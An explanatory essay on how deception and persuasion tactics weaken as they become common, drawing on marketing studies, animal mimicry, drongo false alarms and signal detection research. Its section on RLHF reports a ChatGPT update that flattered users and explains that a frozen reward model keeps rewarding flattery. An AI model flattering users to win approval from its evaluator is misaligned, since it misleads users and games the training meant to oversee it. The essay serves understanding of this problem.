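# Whether persuasion and deception tactics lose power as they become common, and whether AI training takes this into account

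## The idea that deception works best when it is rare

Hotel booking websites often tell visitors that only two rooms are left, or that sixteen other people have viewed the same one. Travellers have little reason to doubt such a notice the first time they see it, but after years of seeing it on every hotel page, they may take it for a sales ploy even when the hotel really is almost full. In February 2019, the British consultancy Trinity McQueen asked a representative sample of 2,102 British adults to imagine booking a room for the following week and showed them nine real messages of this kind. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Consumers Are Becoming Wise to Your Nudge*, 65 percent read the messages as sales pressure, 49 percent said they were likely to distrust the company, and 16 percent believed the claims.

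Those answers fit the general idea that the success of a persuasion or deception tactic depends on how often people meet it. A tactic is any repeatable way for a sender to get a receiver to believe, approve or do something. Its *prevalence* is the share of the messages a receiver meets that use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trick works on 30% of receivers when 1% of messages use it, but on only 10% when half of messages do. The drop of 20 percentage points is the trick's *prevalence loss*, the success a tactic loses because it has become common.

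Some tactics are honest. When a hotel website says "only two rooms left", that is useful information if two rooms are left. If the site shows the message regardless of how many rooms are left, the message is an *exploit*, meaning a tactic that wins belief or approval whether or not it deserves to. This is a problem for honest hotels because customers see the same words in both cases.

The survey is weaker evidence than it seems that tactics lose power as they become common. It recorded people's answers about an imaginary booking at only one point in time, so it can't show that belief has fallen. What people buy may also differ from what they say. In an experiment summarised in NYU Stern's *Only One Left at this Price!*, Anindya Ghose of New York University and three colleagues randomly assigned messages to nearly 6,000 customers of a large Asian fashion retailer. Warnings that only a few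 items remained could still raise sales slightly, but customers then returned many of the goods. Once the researchers accounted for returns, the warnings did no better than friendlier messages, such as an offer to find the right size. So a worn-out tactic can still raise initial sales somewhat, while the losses may appear later, where the sender isn't measuring them.

### Three curves

A trick that receivers can learn to spot should work best when it is rare and less well as it becomes common. Biologists call this pattern negative frequency dependence. Each use gives receivers another chance to notice the trick. It also makes the signal less reliable, so receivers eventually do better to ignore it.

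The line can also be flat. People learn nothing from a forgery that nobody ever detects, so it may work as well the thousandth time as the first. Or the line can rise, which is positive frequency dependence. A rumour, for instance, might gain credibility because people hear it from several acquaintances who seem to have learned it separately. Real curves can be less regular, and one could stay level until a tactic is common enough for people to start talking about it, then drop sharply. The shape depends as much on the receivers as on the trick. As the same false notice becomes more common, it could lose its effect on people who find out afterwards that the hotel had forty empty rooms, but keep its effect on people who never find out.

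A tactic can keep spreading even as each use becomes less effective. In the invented example, 10 of 1,000 messages use the trick at the low prevalence and win over about 3 receivers. At the high prevalence, 500 use it and win over about 50, so the senders together gain far more even though each message is less likely to work. Each sender also bears only part of the lost effectiveness, because a website that invents a shortage weakens the notices on every other website too. The Trinity McQueen researcher who wrote up the survey compared this to antibiotic resistance, and worried that shops might weaken appeals that health campaigns also rely on.

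### Prevalence, exposure and public knowledge

Prevalence is easy to confuse with exposure, the number of times a person has encountered the tactic. Someone who gets two emails a week, one of them a scam, faces a prevalence of one half but has hardly any exposure. Someone who gets 300 emails a day, three of them scams, faces a prevalence of one in a hundred but sees more than a thousand scams a year. Public knowledge that a tactic exists is different from both, because people can learn about scam emails from a newspaper warning without ever having received one.

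In practice all of these tend to increase together, which makes it hard to tell which one weakens a tactic. Three marketing researchers, Jillian Hmurovic, Cait Lamberton and Kelly Goldsmith, tried to reproduce the effect of countdown clocks on online offers. They varied the size of the discount and the kind of product, but the clocks never made people more likely to buy or willing to pay more, as Lamberton recounts in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*. The researchers attribute this to persuasion knowledge, which is shoppers' awareness that marketers are trying to manipulate them. When they offered 30 percent off a pizza for one day only, some participants wondered whether the restaurant had ingredients about to expire.

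That is good evidence that online shoppers are wary of the clocks, but weaker evidence of how they became wary. Comparing the same offer with and without a clock cannot separate shoppers who have seen hundreds of clocks from shoppers who have only heard that they are a gimmick. Lamberton also points to a cause unrelated to either: online, a customer who dislikes the pressure can easily look elsewhere, while a customer in a shop would have to drive somewhere else. In the mid-1960s the American chain Kmart began switching on a flashing blue light, a forerunner of the countdown clock, to announce a steep discount lasting an hour or less. By the same account, this worked for decades, while countless retailers adopted similar tactics. If such tactics lost power simply by becoming common, the blue light would probably have stopped working sooner.

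### From butterflies to soap advertisements

The idea has an older source in biology. In 1861 the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates proposed that some harmless butterflies escape birds by looking like foul-tasting ones, which birds have learned to avoid by eating them. While mimics are scarce, most butterflies with the pattern taste bad, so a bird does well to avoid them all. As mimics multiply, more of the birds that try one get a good meal, and the pattern becomes a weaker warning, which harms both the mimics and the foul-tasting species. Mimicry should therefore work less well as mimics become more common, a prediction that biologists have since tested by experiment. An honest signal works better as it becomes more common. In 1878 Fritz Müller, a German naturalist in Brazil, explained why several foul-tasting species would come to share one pattern. A bird that learns to avoid one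 of these species avoids them all, so each additional foul-tasting butterfly with the pattern helps protect the rest.

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow applied this picture of predators and prey to advertising and politics in his column *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention* (*Locus*, January 2018). He began with the fading advertisements on old brick buildings that told passers-by to use Pear's Soap. He reasoned that the slogan must once have sold soap, because advertisers painted it everywhere. Then "through repetition, through disappointments, through experience" people stopped responding, and companies now sell similar products with louder and stranger promises.

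His later examples play out faster. For a while, everyone's friends seemed to be asking for help with their cows in Farmville, an online farming game made by Zynga. Then the craze passed, and Zynga's share price collapsed in 2012. The teasing headlines of the website Upworthy went, in his telling, from compelling to annoying to a joke. Doctorow lost half a day to a browser game called Universal Paperclips, then abruptly lost interest. In each case, somebody finds a way to exploit a weakness in people's attention, the world seems to change overnight, and people then become resistant.

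Doctorow applied this to Cambridge Analytica, a firm that targeted political messages on Facebook and was taking credit for both the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. He advised treating that claim as a sales pitch. Even if it was true, he saw no reason to think the method would last longer than the headlines had, and he predicted that "today's devastating superweapon will be tomorrow's stone axe." He still expected someone to look for new weak spots, because finding one can bring a lot of money and power, and he expected people to develop new defences in response.

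The column also describes an exception. Most people who try a slot machine find it compelling at first and dull after a few dollars, but a small number never adapt, and they lose enough money to sustain the industry. Farmville earned far less from each devoted player, so when most players lost interest, Zynga could not pay for the research needed to find another weakness to exploit. In an election, a small group of susceptible voters is not enough to win. Whether adaptation defeats a tactic therefore depends on how many people have become resistant, how many the sender needs, and how much each is worth to the sender. A tactic's average success can fall a long way while it remains profitable and continues to ruin the people it still works on.

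Doctorow supports his argument with a series of vivid cases but no measurements. In a post introducing his podcast reading of the column, Craphound's *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention* (2020), he put the rule more broadly, writing that a large slice of any population will eventually adapt to any stimulus. "Eventually" sets no time limit, and a tactic that takes thirty years to wear out can do harm throughout that time.

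His cases also mix up different causes. The bored gambler has adapted to his own exposure, and would have done so even if his were the only slot machine in the country. Players may abandon a game because it is repetitive, without ever deciding that it was manipulating them, and boredom with a toy may not be the same process as suspicion of a lie. Old tactics can also come back. A reader commented under the column that five-second video advertisements, which have time for only a product, a logo and a tagline, look very much like the soap slogan. The column does establish that the falling curve is a plausible default for tricks people can see and tire of, but not how steep the curve is or how many tricks are of that kind.

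### How developers train AI models on approval

All the receivers so far, birds included, can learn. That matters for AI because developers shape their systems partly by rewarding whatever wins approval.

A language model starts out as a program that continues text, so it may answer a question and then drift to unrelated subjects. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, and the day on which 2009 began. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers. They then ask people to compare responses to the same prompt, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which response people will choose. Finally, the language model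 writes many responses, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of response that scored high. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learned preference models replace hand-written reward functions, so nobody has to write a formula for a good answer.

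The usual way to train a reward model, called the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the choices people made. Whether a response is true affects its score only to the extent that it influenced those choices. If people tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct but hesitant one, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly.

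Developers reward more than approval. In mathematics and programming, they can often check the answer itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's training takes into account correctness, helpfulness and safety, as well as whether users like the answers. The post also acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. Such flattery is an exploit in the sense given above, because it earns a good rating whether or not the answer is good.

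The *evaluator* is whoever or whatever does the scoring, and it need not be a reward model. People still do some of the scoring. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Another language model can also compare two responses against a written principle, or mark one against a checklist made for that prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while judgments from AI models are consistent but more biased. This kind of training is an *optimizer*, a process that searches for whatever scores highest. A consistent bias is easier for an optimizer to exploit than noise, because a trick that works once will probably work again.

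A *fixed evaluator* does not change its judgments in response to the outputs it has evaluated. A reward model that developers freeze before the final stage of training is a fixed evaluator. A human rater can come close if they judge each answer separately and never learn which of the attractive answers were false.

Many evaluators are fixed only for a while. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) contrasts training against a frozen reward model with a loop in which developers keep retraining the reward model on the language model's latest outputs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) documents such a loop for commercial chat models. Its reward models predicted people's choices in later batches of ordinary chat data only 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A version whose training included the newest batch reached 74 percent on that batch.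 Evidently a frozen evaluator goes out of date. Retraining brings it closer to people's latest choices, but this helps against an exploit only if those people have begun to see through it.

A bird that has eaten enough harmless butterflies that look like poisonous ones starts to ignore their warning colours, and a traveller who has seen enough "last room" messages starts to doubt them. A frozen reward model cannot learn from repetition in this way. It gives the same flattering answer to the same question the same score however many times it has seen it, so flattery does not become less effective on the model as it becomes more common.

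## Animal mimicry and false alarms

Biologists can test more directly than marketing researchers whether deception loses power as it becomes common, because they can control the number of deceivers and count how many get eaten. Much of their work concerns Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species has the warning pattern of a harmful one. Bates proposed it to explain the butterflies he studied.

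Suppose a wood contains 100 butterflies with the same orange wings, 90 of them foul-tasting and 10 harmless. A young bird that tries one has a nine in ten chance of getting a foul-tasting one. After a few of these it avoids all orange butterflies, including the harmless ones. Then 90 more harmless butterflies arrive, and a bird's first catch is now slightly more likely to be harmless than foul-tasting. Some birds will learn that orange butterflies are good to eat, and others will need more bad meals before they start avoiding them. Birds can't tell the two kinds apart, so they attack more of both. Each additional mimic suffers only a tiny part of the harm it causes, as does a website that invents a shortage.

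Birds can learn this way because they survive bad meals, but a predator that attacks a coral snake may die of the bite. Where coral snakes live, predators that attack anything with red, yellow and black rings therefore leave fewer young, and over many generations the local predators evolve to avoid the rings from birth. They then also avoid harmless kingsnakes with similar rings.

### Clay snakes in Arizona and the Carolinas

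In 2001 the biologists David Pfennig, Karin Pfennig and William Harcombe published a field test of this idea. According to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), they made about 1,200 clay snakes and placed them in threes at 40 sites, 22 in areas with coral snakes and 18 in areas without. In each group, one snake had a kingsnake's rings, one had the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one was plain brown. They included the striped snake to check whether predators simply avoid bright colours. Weeks later the researchers collected the snakes and looked for tooth marks, and Karin Pfennig scored the damage without knowing where each snake had been.

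If predators paid no attention to pattern, a third of the attacks would fall on the ringed snakes. Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, reports that where coral snakes lived in Arizona, only about 13 percent of attacks were on ringed snakes. Outside the coral snakes' range, the figure was about 50 percent in Arizona and 65 percent in North Carolina. Both are well above a third, so predators there attacked ringed snakes more than the others, perhaps because bright rings are easy to see. According to UT Austin, attacks on ringed snakes increased gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, as coral snakes became rarer.

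This is good evidence that a false warning depends on true ones, but the experiment only compared places with more and fewer coral snakes. It did not test whether adding the harmless kingsnakes that mimic them would change the predators' behavior. If the predators' caution is inherited, any such change would take generations.

Adding mimics may not have the same effect as removing harmful animals. In a computer simulation, *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* found that protection depended on the absolute number of harmful animals, and that extra mimics often did the harmful species no damage. Earlier experiments that seemed to show damage had kept the total number of prey constant, so every added mimic also meant one harmful animal fewer, and either change could have weakened the warning. Similarly, if false "last room" messages on hotel sites replace true ones,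 travellers lose a reason to believe them. If the false messages are added to an unchanged number of true ones, a traveller who ignores them all still misses just as many rooms, and might do better to keep heeding them.

### Warnings that gain from company

An honest warning, by contrast, should protect each animal better as it becomes more common. Müller argued this for foul-tasting species that share a pattern. Suppose the birds in a valley have to kill 50 butterflies of any one pattern before they all learn to avoid it. A species of only 100 butterflies with its own pattern loses half its members. If it shares a pattern with another foul-tasting species of 10,000, the two lose 50 between them, or about one butterfly in 200. Biologists call this Müllerian mimicry, although the shared pattern doesn't deceive the birds.

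Field experiments support the arithmetic. Chouteau, Arias and Joron, in *Warning signals are under positive frequency-dependent selection in nature*, put soft imitation butterflies in different parts of the Amazon and found that a warning pattern works better where it is more common. Medina, Exnerová and colleagues (2025), in *Global selection on insect antipredator coloration*, put out 15,018 paper moths at 21 sites on six continents. According to GBIF's summary of the experiment, *Predator competition and environmental context shape antipredator colour strategies*, unusual warning colours did badly where familiar ones dominated. Camouflage, by contrast, did better where other camouflaged prey were rare.

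Müller's theory predicts that species will converge on common patterns, yet *Balanced polymorphisms and their divergence in a Heliconius butterfly* points to dozens of established patterns in a single group of tropical butterflies. Honest and dishonest mimicry also overlap. Science News' *Rethinking Bad Taste* reports that some biologists doubt that any two species taste equally bad. A mildly unpleasant butterfly that shares its pattern with a revolting one is partly honest, since it does taste bad, and partly a free rider, since its pattern suggests that it tastes worse than it does.

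For hotels, Müller's logic implies that a thousand true "last room" notices would make travellers more likely to hurry, not less.

### When rarity alone is an advantage

Some animals benefit from being rare without imitating anything. A bird that hunts moths on bark gets used to looking for the common kind and overlooks the others. Biologists call it apostatic selection when predators eat a common kind of prey out of proportion to its numbers.

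An advantage from simply being rare is easy to confuse with mimicry, because success falls with prevalence in both. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) uses damselflies to separate the two. In many species some females look like males, which may spare them long and dangerous matings. If the disguise works by deception, its success should depend on how many such females there are for each real male. But males may instead learn to look for whichever kind of female is most common, in which case the resemblance to males is irrelevant and only the proportions among the females matter. Ground snakes raise a similar question. They come in four colour patterns, one of which imitates a coral snake. The University of Michigan's *Mimicking venomous snakes* reports that each pattern does well only when it is rare, including plain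 brown, which can hardly be a false warning.

The effect can appear quickly in wild blue jays. For *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders* (2009), Fitzpatrick, Shook and Izally glued half a peanut under each of 50 clay salamanders and hid them in trays of leaf litter in Tennessee. For six days, 45 were plain and 5 had a stripe. On the seventh day the researchers put out 25 of each, and birds attacked 16 plain and 6 striped. They then reversed the original proportions for six days and repeated the test, and birds attacked 19 striped and 11 plain. The rare kind had the advantage within a day or two of each change. But Fitzpatrick and colleagues also cite experiments in which birds switched to attacking the rarer kind when food was very dense.

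### Blue jays and digital moths

Alan Bond and Alan Kamil of the University of Nebraska studied how such hunting affects the prey over many generations. Their captive jays searched a computer screen for a small triangular "moth" on a speckled grey background. A jay got food for pecking a moth. Many screens had no moth, and on those the jay could peck elsewhere to move on. A jay that overlooked a moth got no sign of its mistake, as in the wild.

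*The Evolution of Virtual Ecology* (Kamil and Bond, 2001) describes the first version, published in 1998. It began with six jays and 240 moths, 80 in each of three fixed patterns. At the end of each day, the computer deleted the moths that the jays had found and copied the survivors until there were 240 again, so each day was one generation. Each pattern soon settled at the same level regardless of its starting number, and the best-hidden pattern was the most common. When the researchers cut back the most common pattern and added more of another, the population returned to those levels. The jays became more likely to find a pattern as it became more common.

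Next, the researchers introduced new patterns. One spread until the jays learned to spot it, then declined and levelled off. Another was so well hidden that only two of the six jays had learned to see it after fifty generations. It took over the population, and the older patterns would have died out if the researchers had not kept at least five moths of each. So receivers that learn limit a trick only if enough of them can detect it.

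The jays' attention seems to have shifted between patterns, so they could miss one they knew well while looking for another. In an interview with Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Bond and Kamil 2002*, Bond said it had never made sense to him that the jays were simply learning new patterns and forgetting old ones, because animals don't forget so quickly what their food looks like. In one experiment, jays became better at spotting a moth when they met eight of the same kind in a row. In another, a run of one pattern made them worse at finding a different pattern that was better hidden.

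### Moths bred by a formula

In the 1998 experiment, only the frequency of each pattern could change, not the patterns themselves. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) gave the moths a simple genetic code for their wings, so that new patterns could evolve. Four jays hunted the 200 moths in each generation. A moth that the jays overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average one they found, and among the moths they found, those that took longer to spot were slightly more likely to become parents. The computer combined the parents' codes, added random mutations and showed the offspring to the jays the next day. The researchers ran the experiment three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time.

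They also ran two kinds of control on the computer alone, with 200 lineages of each. In the first kind, parents were chosen at random. In the second, a formula replaced the jays. Bond and Kamil used the results from all three jay lineages to work out how the chance of finding a moth depended on how well it matched the background. Jays find a well-hidden moth more easily when the other moths are well hidden too, apparently because they search more carefully, and the formula allowed for that. But it didn't account for how common each pattern was, so at a given average level of camouflage, a moth had the same chance of breeding whether it was the only one of its kind or one of 150 lookalikes.

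The formula replaced the jays much as a frozen reward model replaces people, so the experiment roughly compares a fixed evaluator with one whose judgments change with what it has recently seen.

The moths that faced live jays became harder to find. Their average score on a camouflage index rose from 0.47 to 0.60, higher than in the unselected lineages. Camouflage improved faster and ended higher in the lineages bred by the formula, but all three jay lineages ended more varied. A measure of how much the moths differed from one another rose from 0.27 to 0.53 under the jays.

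Under the formula, a well-camouflaged pattern keeps its advantage however many moths have it, so the population can converge on the best pattern. With live jays, a pattern loses its advantage as it spreads because the jays get better at finding it. Odd-looking moths with only moderate camouflage survive because the birds are looking for something else. The trial records support this explanation. Among the best-hidden moths, jays were much more likely to miss one that looked unlike the last moth they had found. Their accuracy also rose and fell in a cycle of about ten generations, as if they kept learning to find one pattern and then had trouble finding the one that replaced it.

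The comparison has limits. The experiment had only three jay lineages, all hunted by the same four birds, which became more accurate from one lineage to the next. One lineage ended up not significantly more varied than the moths that nothing had hunted, so part of the gap may exist because the formula reduced variety rather than because the jays increased it. The moths also didn't settle into a few distinct forms, as many real species do. Bond told Sridhar that he would now simulate the birds as well, with a "robojay" that hunts as real jays do, which would allow many more runs. Other researchers tried to evolve camouflage against free-flying birds in *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*, but the improvements were fairly weak and varied from run to run. When human volunteers searched for the prey on a screen, some populations even became more conspicuous.

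The formula scored only how well a moth matched its background, and a close match really does hide moths. A reward model may also reward confidence or flattery. The formula therefore shows what happens when a good trick keeps working however common it becomes, but not what happens when an evaluator rewards the wrong features.

Bond and Kamil did not show the formula's moths to live jays, which would have been the closest animal equivalent to training an AI system against a frozen evaluator and then releasing it to the public. It isn't clear how the jays would have done. The moths would have been well hidden, but they would also have looked alike, so a jay that found a few might soon have found many more.

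### False alarms in the Kalahari

*Colour Polymorphism Protects Prey Individuals and Populations Against Predation* (Karpestam, Merilaita and Forsman, 2016) found that predators perform worse when their prey comes in several colour forms. Unlike a moth, whose wing colours are fixed, a bird that deceives with its voice can change its signal from one minute to the next.

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, follows meerkats and other animals around the Kalahari Desert and gives an alarm call when a predator approaches. The animals run for cover. Having a lookout lets them spend less time watching for danger and more time feeding. But when one of them finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give the alarm with no predator in sight and take what the fleeing animal leaves behind. Stolen food makes up 23 percent of what drongos eat by weight.

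Flower, Gribble and Ridley followed 64 wild drongos for almost 850 hours and saw 688 attempted thefts (*Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird*, 2014). A single drongo has between 9 and 32 calls. Of the 51 types of false alarm known in the whole population, 45 copy the alarms of other species.

To find out whether the variety matters, they gave food to 22 pied babblers, another bird that drongos rob, and played each of them three alarms at 20-minute intervals. When all three alarms were the same, the babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third than after the first. When the third was different, they stayed away from their food as long as they had after the first. The result was the same whether the switch was from a drongo's own alarm to a copied starling alarm or the reverse, so the change itself kept the babblers responding, not the particular call that came last.

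Wild drongos switched to a different alarm call in about 74 percent of 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, and they were more likely to switch if the previous attempt had failed. After a failure, drongos that switched were more likely to get the food, though this result comes from 60 attempts and is barely statistically significant. The drongos also chose when to switch, so something else about those attempts might explain their success. The playback experiment makes that less likely, because the researchers chose the calls.

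The experiment does not separate prevalence from exposure. The babblers heard three alarms within 40 minutes, all of them false, so they may have been reacting to the repetition or to the lack of a predator. Either way, a large repertoire lets a drongo deceive often while using each call rarely, much as some human senders vary their tactics. Flower and colleagues doubt that this can work forever, because babblers might get used to the entire repertoire, or learn to recognise a particular drongo and distrust all its calls.

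### From predators to people

The animals in these experiments become harder to fool in different ways. Predators of coral snakes probably inherit their caution, babblers learn it in under an hour, and jays shift their attention among patterns they already know. People can also learn caution and shift their attention, but they aren't born wary of persuasion tactics such as countdown clocks.

People also have weaker reasons than predators to look for deception. A jay that sees through a moth's camouflage gets a meal at once, while someone who sees through a compliment gains nothing comparable and may have enjoyed believing it. How easily people discover a deception also depends on its kind. Those who believe a false promise are disappointed, but a false warning can keep those who heed it from learning that it is false. A fox that avoids every ringed snake, for example, never finds out that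 many are harmless. False warnings might therefore lose their power more slowly than false promises.

People, like other animals, seem to take into account how much a mistake would hurt them. In Pike and Burman's *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (2023), volunteers played predators and sorted harmful "prey" from harmless imitations. Some got a mild electric shock when they attacked harmful prey, and others only a vibration. The results fitted the prediction that crude imitations survive more easily when mistakes hurt more, because predators should tolerate more deception when a wrong attack is more harmful.

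The largest difference between animals and people here is that people can describe a trick to one another. Animals mostly learn about a false signal by encountering it, or inherit caution from ancestors that survived, so their resistance tends to follow the spread of the deception. A person who has been cheated can warn thousands of others who have never seen the trick, and it might then stop working while it is still rare. But people who use such tricks also learn from one another. A shop can copy a competitor's false countdown the same afternoon, while a moth can pass a successful pattern only to its offspring. Because people on both sides can learn this quickly, we can't estimate how long a human trick will last from the day or two that wild jays needed to change their habits.

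## Why people miss rare deceptions

A trick can work better while it is rare, even if nobody learns to recognise it. If nearly all the messages someone receives are honest, believing them without checking saves time and seldom does harm. A person who does check will want strong signs of deception before accusing anyone, because most messages that look slightly odd are honest. Both habits let an occasional lie through, and both should weaken as lies become more common.

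### When believing pays

Suppose a shopkeeper lets customers take goods home and pay later. Each honest customer brings in £1 of profit, each dishonest one costs £9 in lost stock, and the shopkeeper can't tell them apart. If 5 customers in 100 are dishonest, trusting everyone earns £95 and loses £45. If 10 are dishonest, it earns £90 and loses £90, so the shopkeeper breaks even. If 20 are dishonest, it earns £80 and loses £180.

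The same calculation applies to any message. Suppose a person gains *b* by believing an honest message and loses *L* by believing a deceptive one, and a share *p* of messages are deceptive. Believing every message then yields an average of (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* per message, which is positive as long as *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *L*). For the shopkeeper, that threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

If every shopkeeper had the same threshold, dishonest customers would always get credit when they made up 9% of the total and never when they made up 11%, and honest customers would lose their credit at the same point. Real shopkeepers have different profit margins and therefore different thresholds, so credit would disappear gradually. The threshold applies to the total share of dishonest customers, whatever excuses they use, so even a new excuse would fail if too many customers were already using old ones.

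The threshold is much higher for alarms. A meerkat that ignores a true alarm may die, while one that runs from a false alarm loses a few seconds of feeding. Suppose a meerkat loses 100 units by ignoring a true alarm and 1 unit by running from any alarm. If 98 of 100 alarms are false, it loses 200 units by ignoring them all and 100 by running from them all. The two losses become equal only when 99 are false. The formula gives the same threshold. Running from a true alarm saves 99 units (100 minus the 1 lost by running), running from a false one loses 1, and 99/(99 + 1) is 99%. This helps explain why the animals that drongos rob keep responding to alarm calls.

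An email warning that a bank will close the reader's account tonight looks like an alarm, because clicking a link seems a minor inconvenience compared with losing access to one's money. If the email is false, though, the click can do serious harm, since it may lead to a copy of the bank's website that sends the reader's password to a thief. Readers who treat the email as an alarm will keep responding to such messages long after it has stopped being worthwhile.

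People rarely do sums like these. According to truth-default theory, they start by believing what they hear, and this usually serves them well because most communication is honest, as *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* explains. Levine writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) that people who believe by default judge honest messages correctly but fall for lies.

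People keep some of this trust even when an experimenter asks them directly whether a speaker is lying. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined more than 200 studies and found that people correctly judged 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, according to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*. If one statement in 100 were a lie, someone judging at those rates would be right about 61 times in 100, while someone who believed everything would be right 99 times but miss the lie. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* likewise puts accuracy near 100 percent in settings with very little deception.

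### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Even people who look for signs of deception should miss more deceptions when deception is rare. *Signal detection theory* explains this using two factors that affect how many deceptions a person catches. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell deceptive messages from honest ones, and the *decision criterion* is how suspicious a message must look before they call it deceptive. If two people are equally good at noticing odd sender addresses and clumsy wording, but one reports every slightly odd email and the other reports only blatant fakes, the first will catch more deceptions but also wrongly report more honest emails.

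Suppose a person gives every message a suspicion score. Honest messages score 0 on average and deceptive ones score 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here. The curves overlap, so some honest messages score higher than some deceptive ones, and no cutoff score (criterion) can separate the two groups perfectly.

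An *ideal observer* knows both curves and the share of messages that are deceptive, and makes as few mistakes as possible. Suppose it treats a missed deception and a false accusation as equally bad. It should then call a message deceptive whenever, given the score, deception is more likely than honesty. With these two curves, a score of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2) times as likely for a deceptive message as for an honest one. The observer multiplies that figure by the odds of meeting a deceptive message in the first place, *p*/(1 − *p*), and calls the message deceptive if the result is above 1. That happens when

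*x* > 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

If half of all messages are deceptive, the logarithm is zero and the criterion is 1. If 1% are deceptive, the odds are 99 to 1 against deception, the logarithm is about 4.6, and the criterion rises to 3.3. Few deceptive messages reach it, because their average score is only 2.

| Share of messages that are deceptive | Suspicion score needed | Deceptions caught | Honest messages wrongly suspected |
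|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

This observer therefore misses about 90% of deceptive messages when deception is rare and 16% when it is common. The prevalence loss is 74 percentage points, even though the observer is equally able to tell deceptive messages from honest ones in both cases.

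When 1% of messages are deceptive, the observer misses 9 of the 10 deceptive messages in every 1,000, but not through carelessness. It wrongly suspects only about one in 2,000 honest messages. If it had kept its criterion at 1, it would have caught 8 of the 10 but accused about 157 honest senders.

This depends on the two mistakes being equally bad. If missing a deception did 99 times as much harm as a false accusation, the best criterion at a 1% deception rate would be 1 again, and the observer would catch 84% of deceptions. A person guarding something valuable should therefore stay suspicious even when attacks are rare, but experiments are needed to show whether people do.

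### Luggage, emails and deepfakes

The best evidence comes from experiments in which people search for objects. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues had volunteers look for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed a far larger share of the weapons when 2 percent of the bags contained one than when half did. This was mainly because they had raised their criterion for calling an ambiguous shape a weapon, rather than because they had become worse at telling weapons from other objects. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

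Many other experiments have found the same thing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1 to 30 percent of images contained a target with one in which roughly half did. The criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, and the shift was larger when the difference in prevalence was larger. Sensitivity did not change reliably. In individual experiments, lowering prevalence alone has raised the share of missed targets from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

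The true shift may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies reported the most extreme results, which may mean that weaker findings went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include in the analysis. The direction of the effect is much less doubtful. Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effect, since radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

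People also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. Similarly, a person who hasn't seen an email scam for months may stop checking senders' addresses.

Checking identity cards is closer to judging whether a person is deceptive than searching suitcases for knives is. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) showed students a face beside an ID card and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. The card belonged to someone else who looked similar on 80, 50 or 20 percent of trials. The students were worse at catching impostors when impostors were rare. In the first of three experiments, this was because they became more inclined to say that the photographs matched, while their ability to tell matches from mismatches stayed almost the same. In the later experiments, which used photographs taken at least six months or a year apart, the effect was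 larger and that ability also declined. Rarity may therefore make impostors even harder to catch when honest people also look unlike their photographs. Weatherford and colleagues also cite earlier face-matching experiments in which people kept missing rare impostors even when they were warned after mistakes and could reconsider their answers.

The evidence on scam emails is less consistent. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had volunteers handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, some of them containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails, and an attack was significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox": the better an automatic filter is at removing attacks, the worse people become at spotting the ones that get through. They also suggest that an attacker could cause this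 effect deliberately.

The filter would still be worth having. Each volunteer faced 60 attacks at the 20 percent rate and only three at the 1 percent rate. Even if all three succeeded, more attacks would succeed at the 20 percent rate unless volunteers caught at least 95 percent of the 60.

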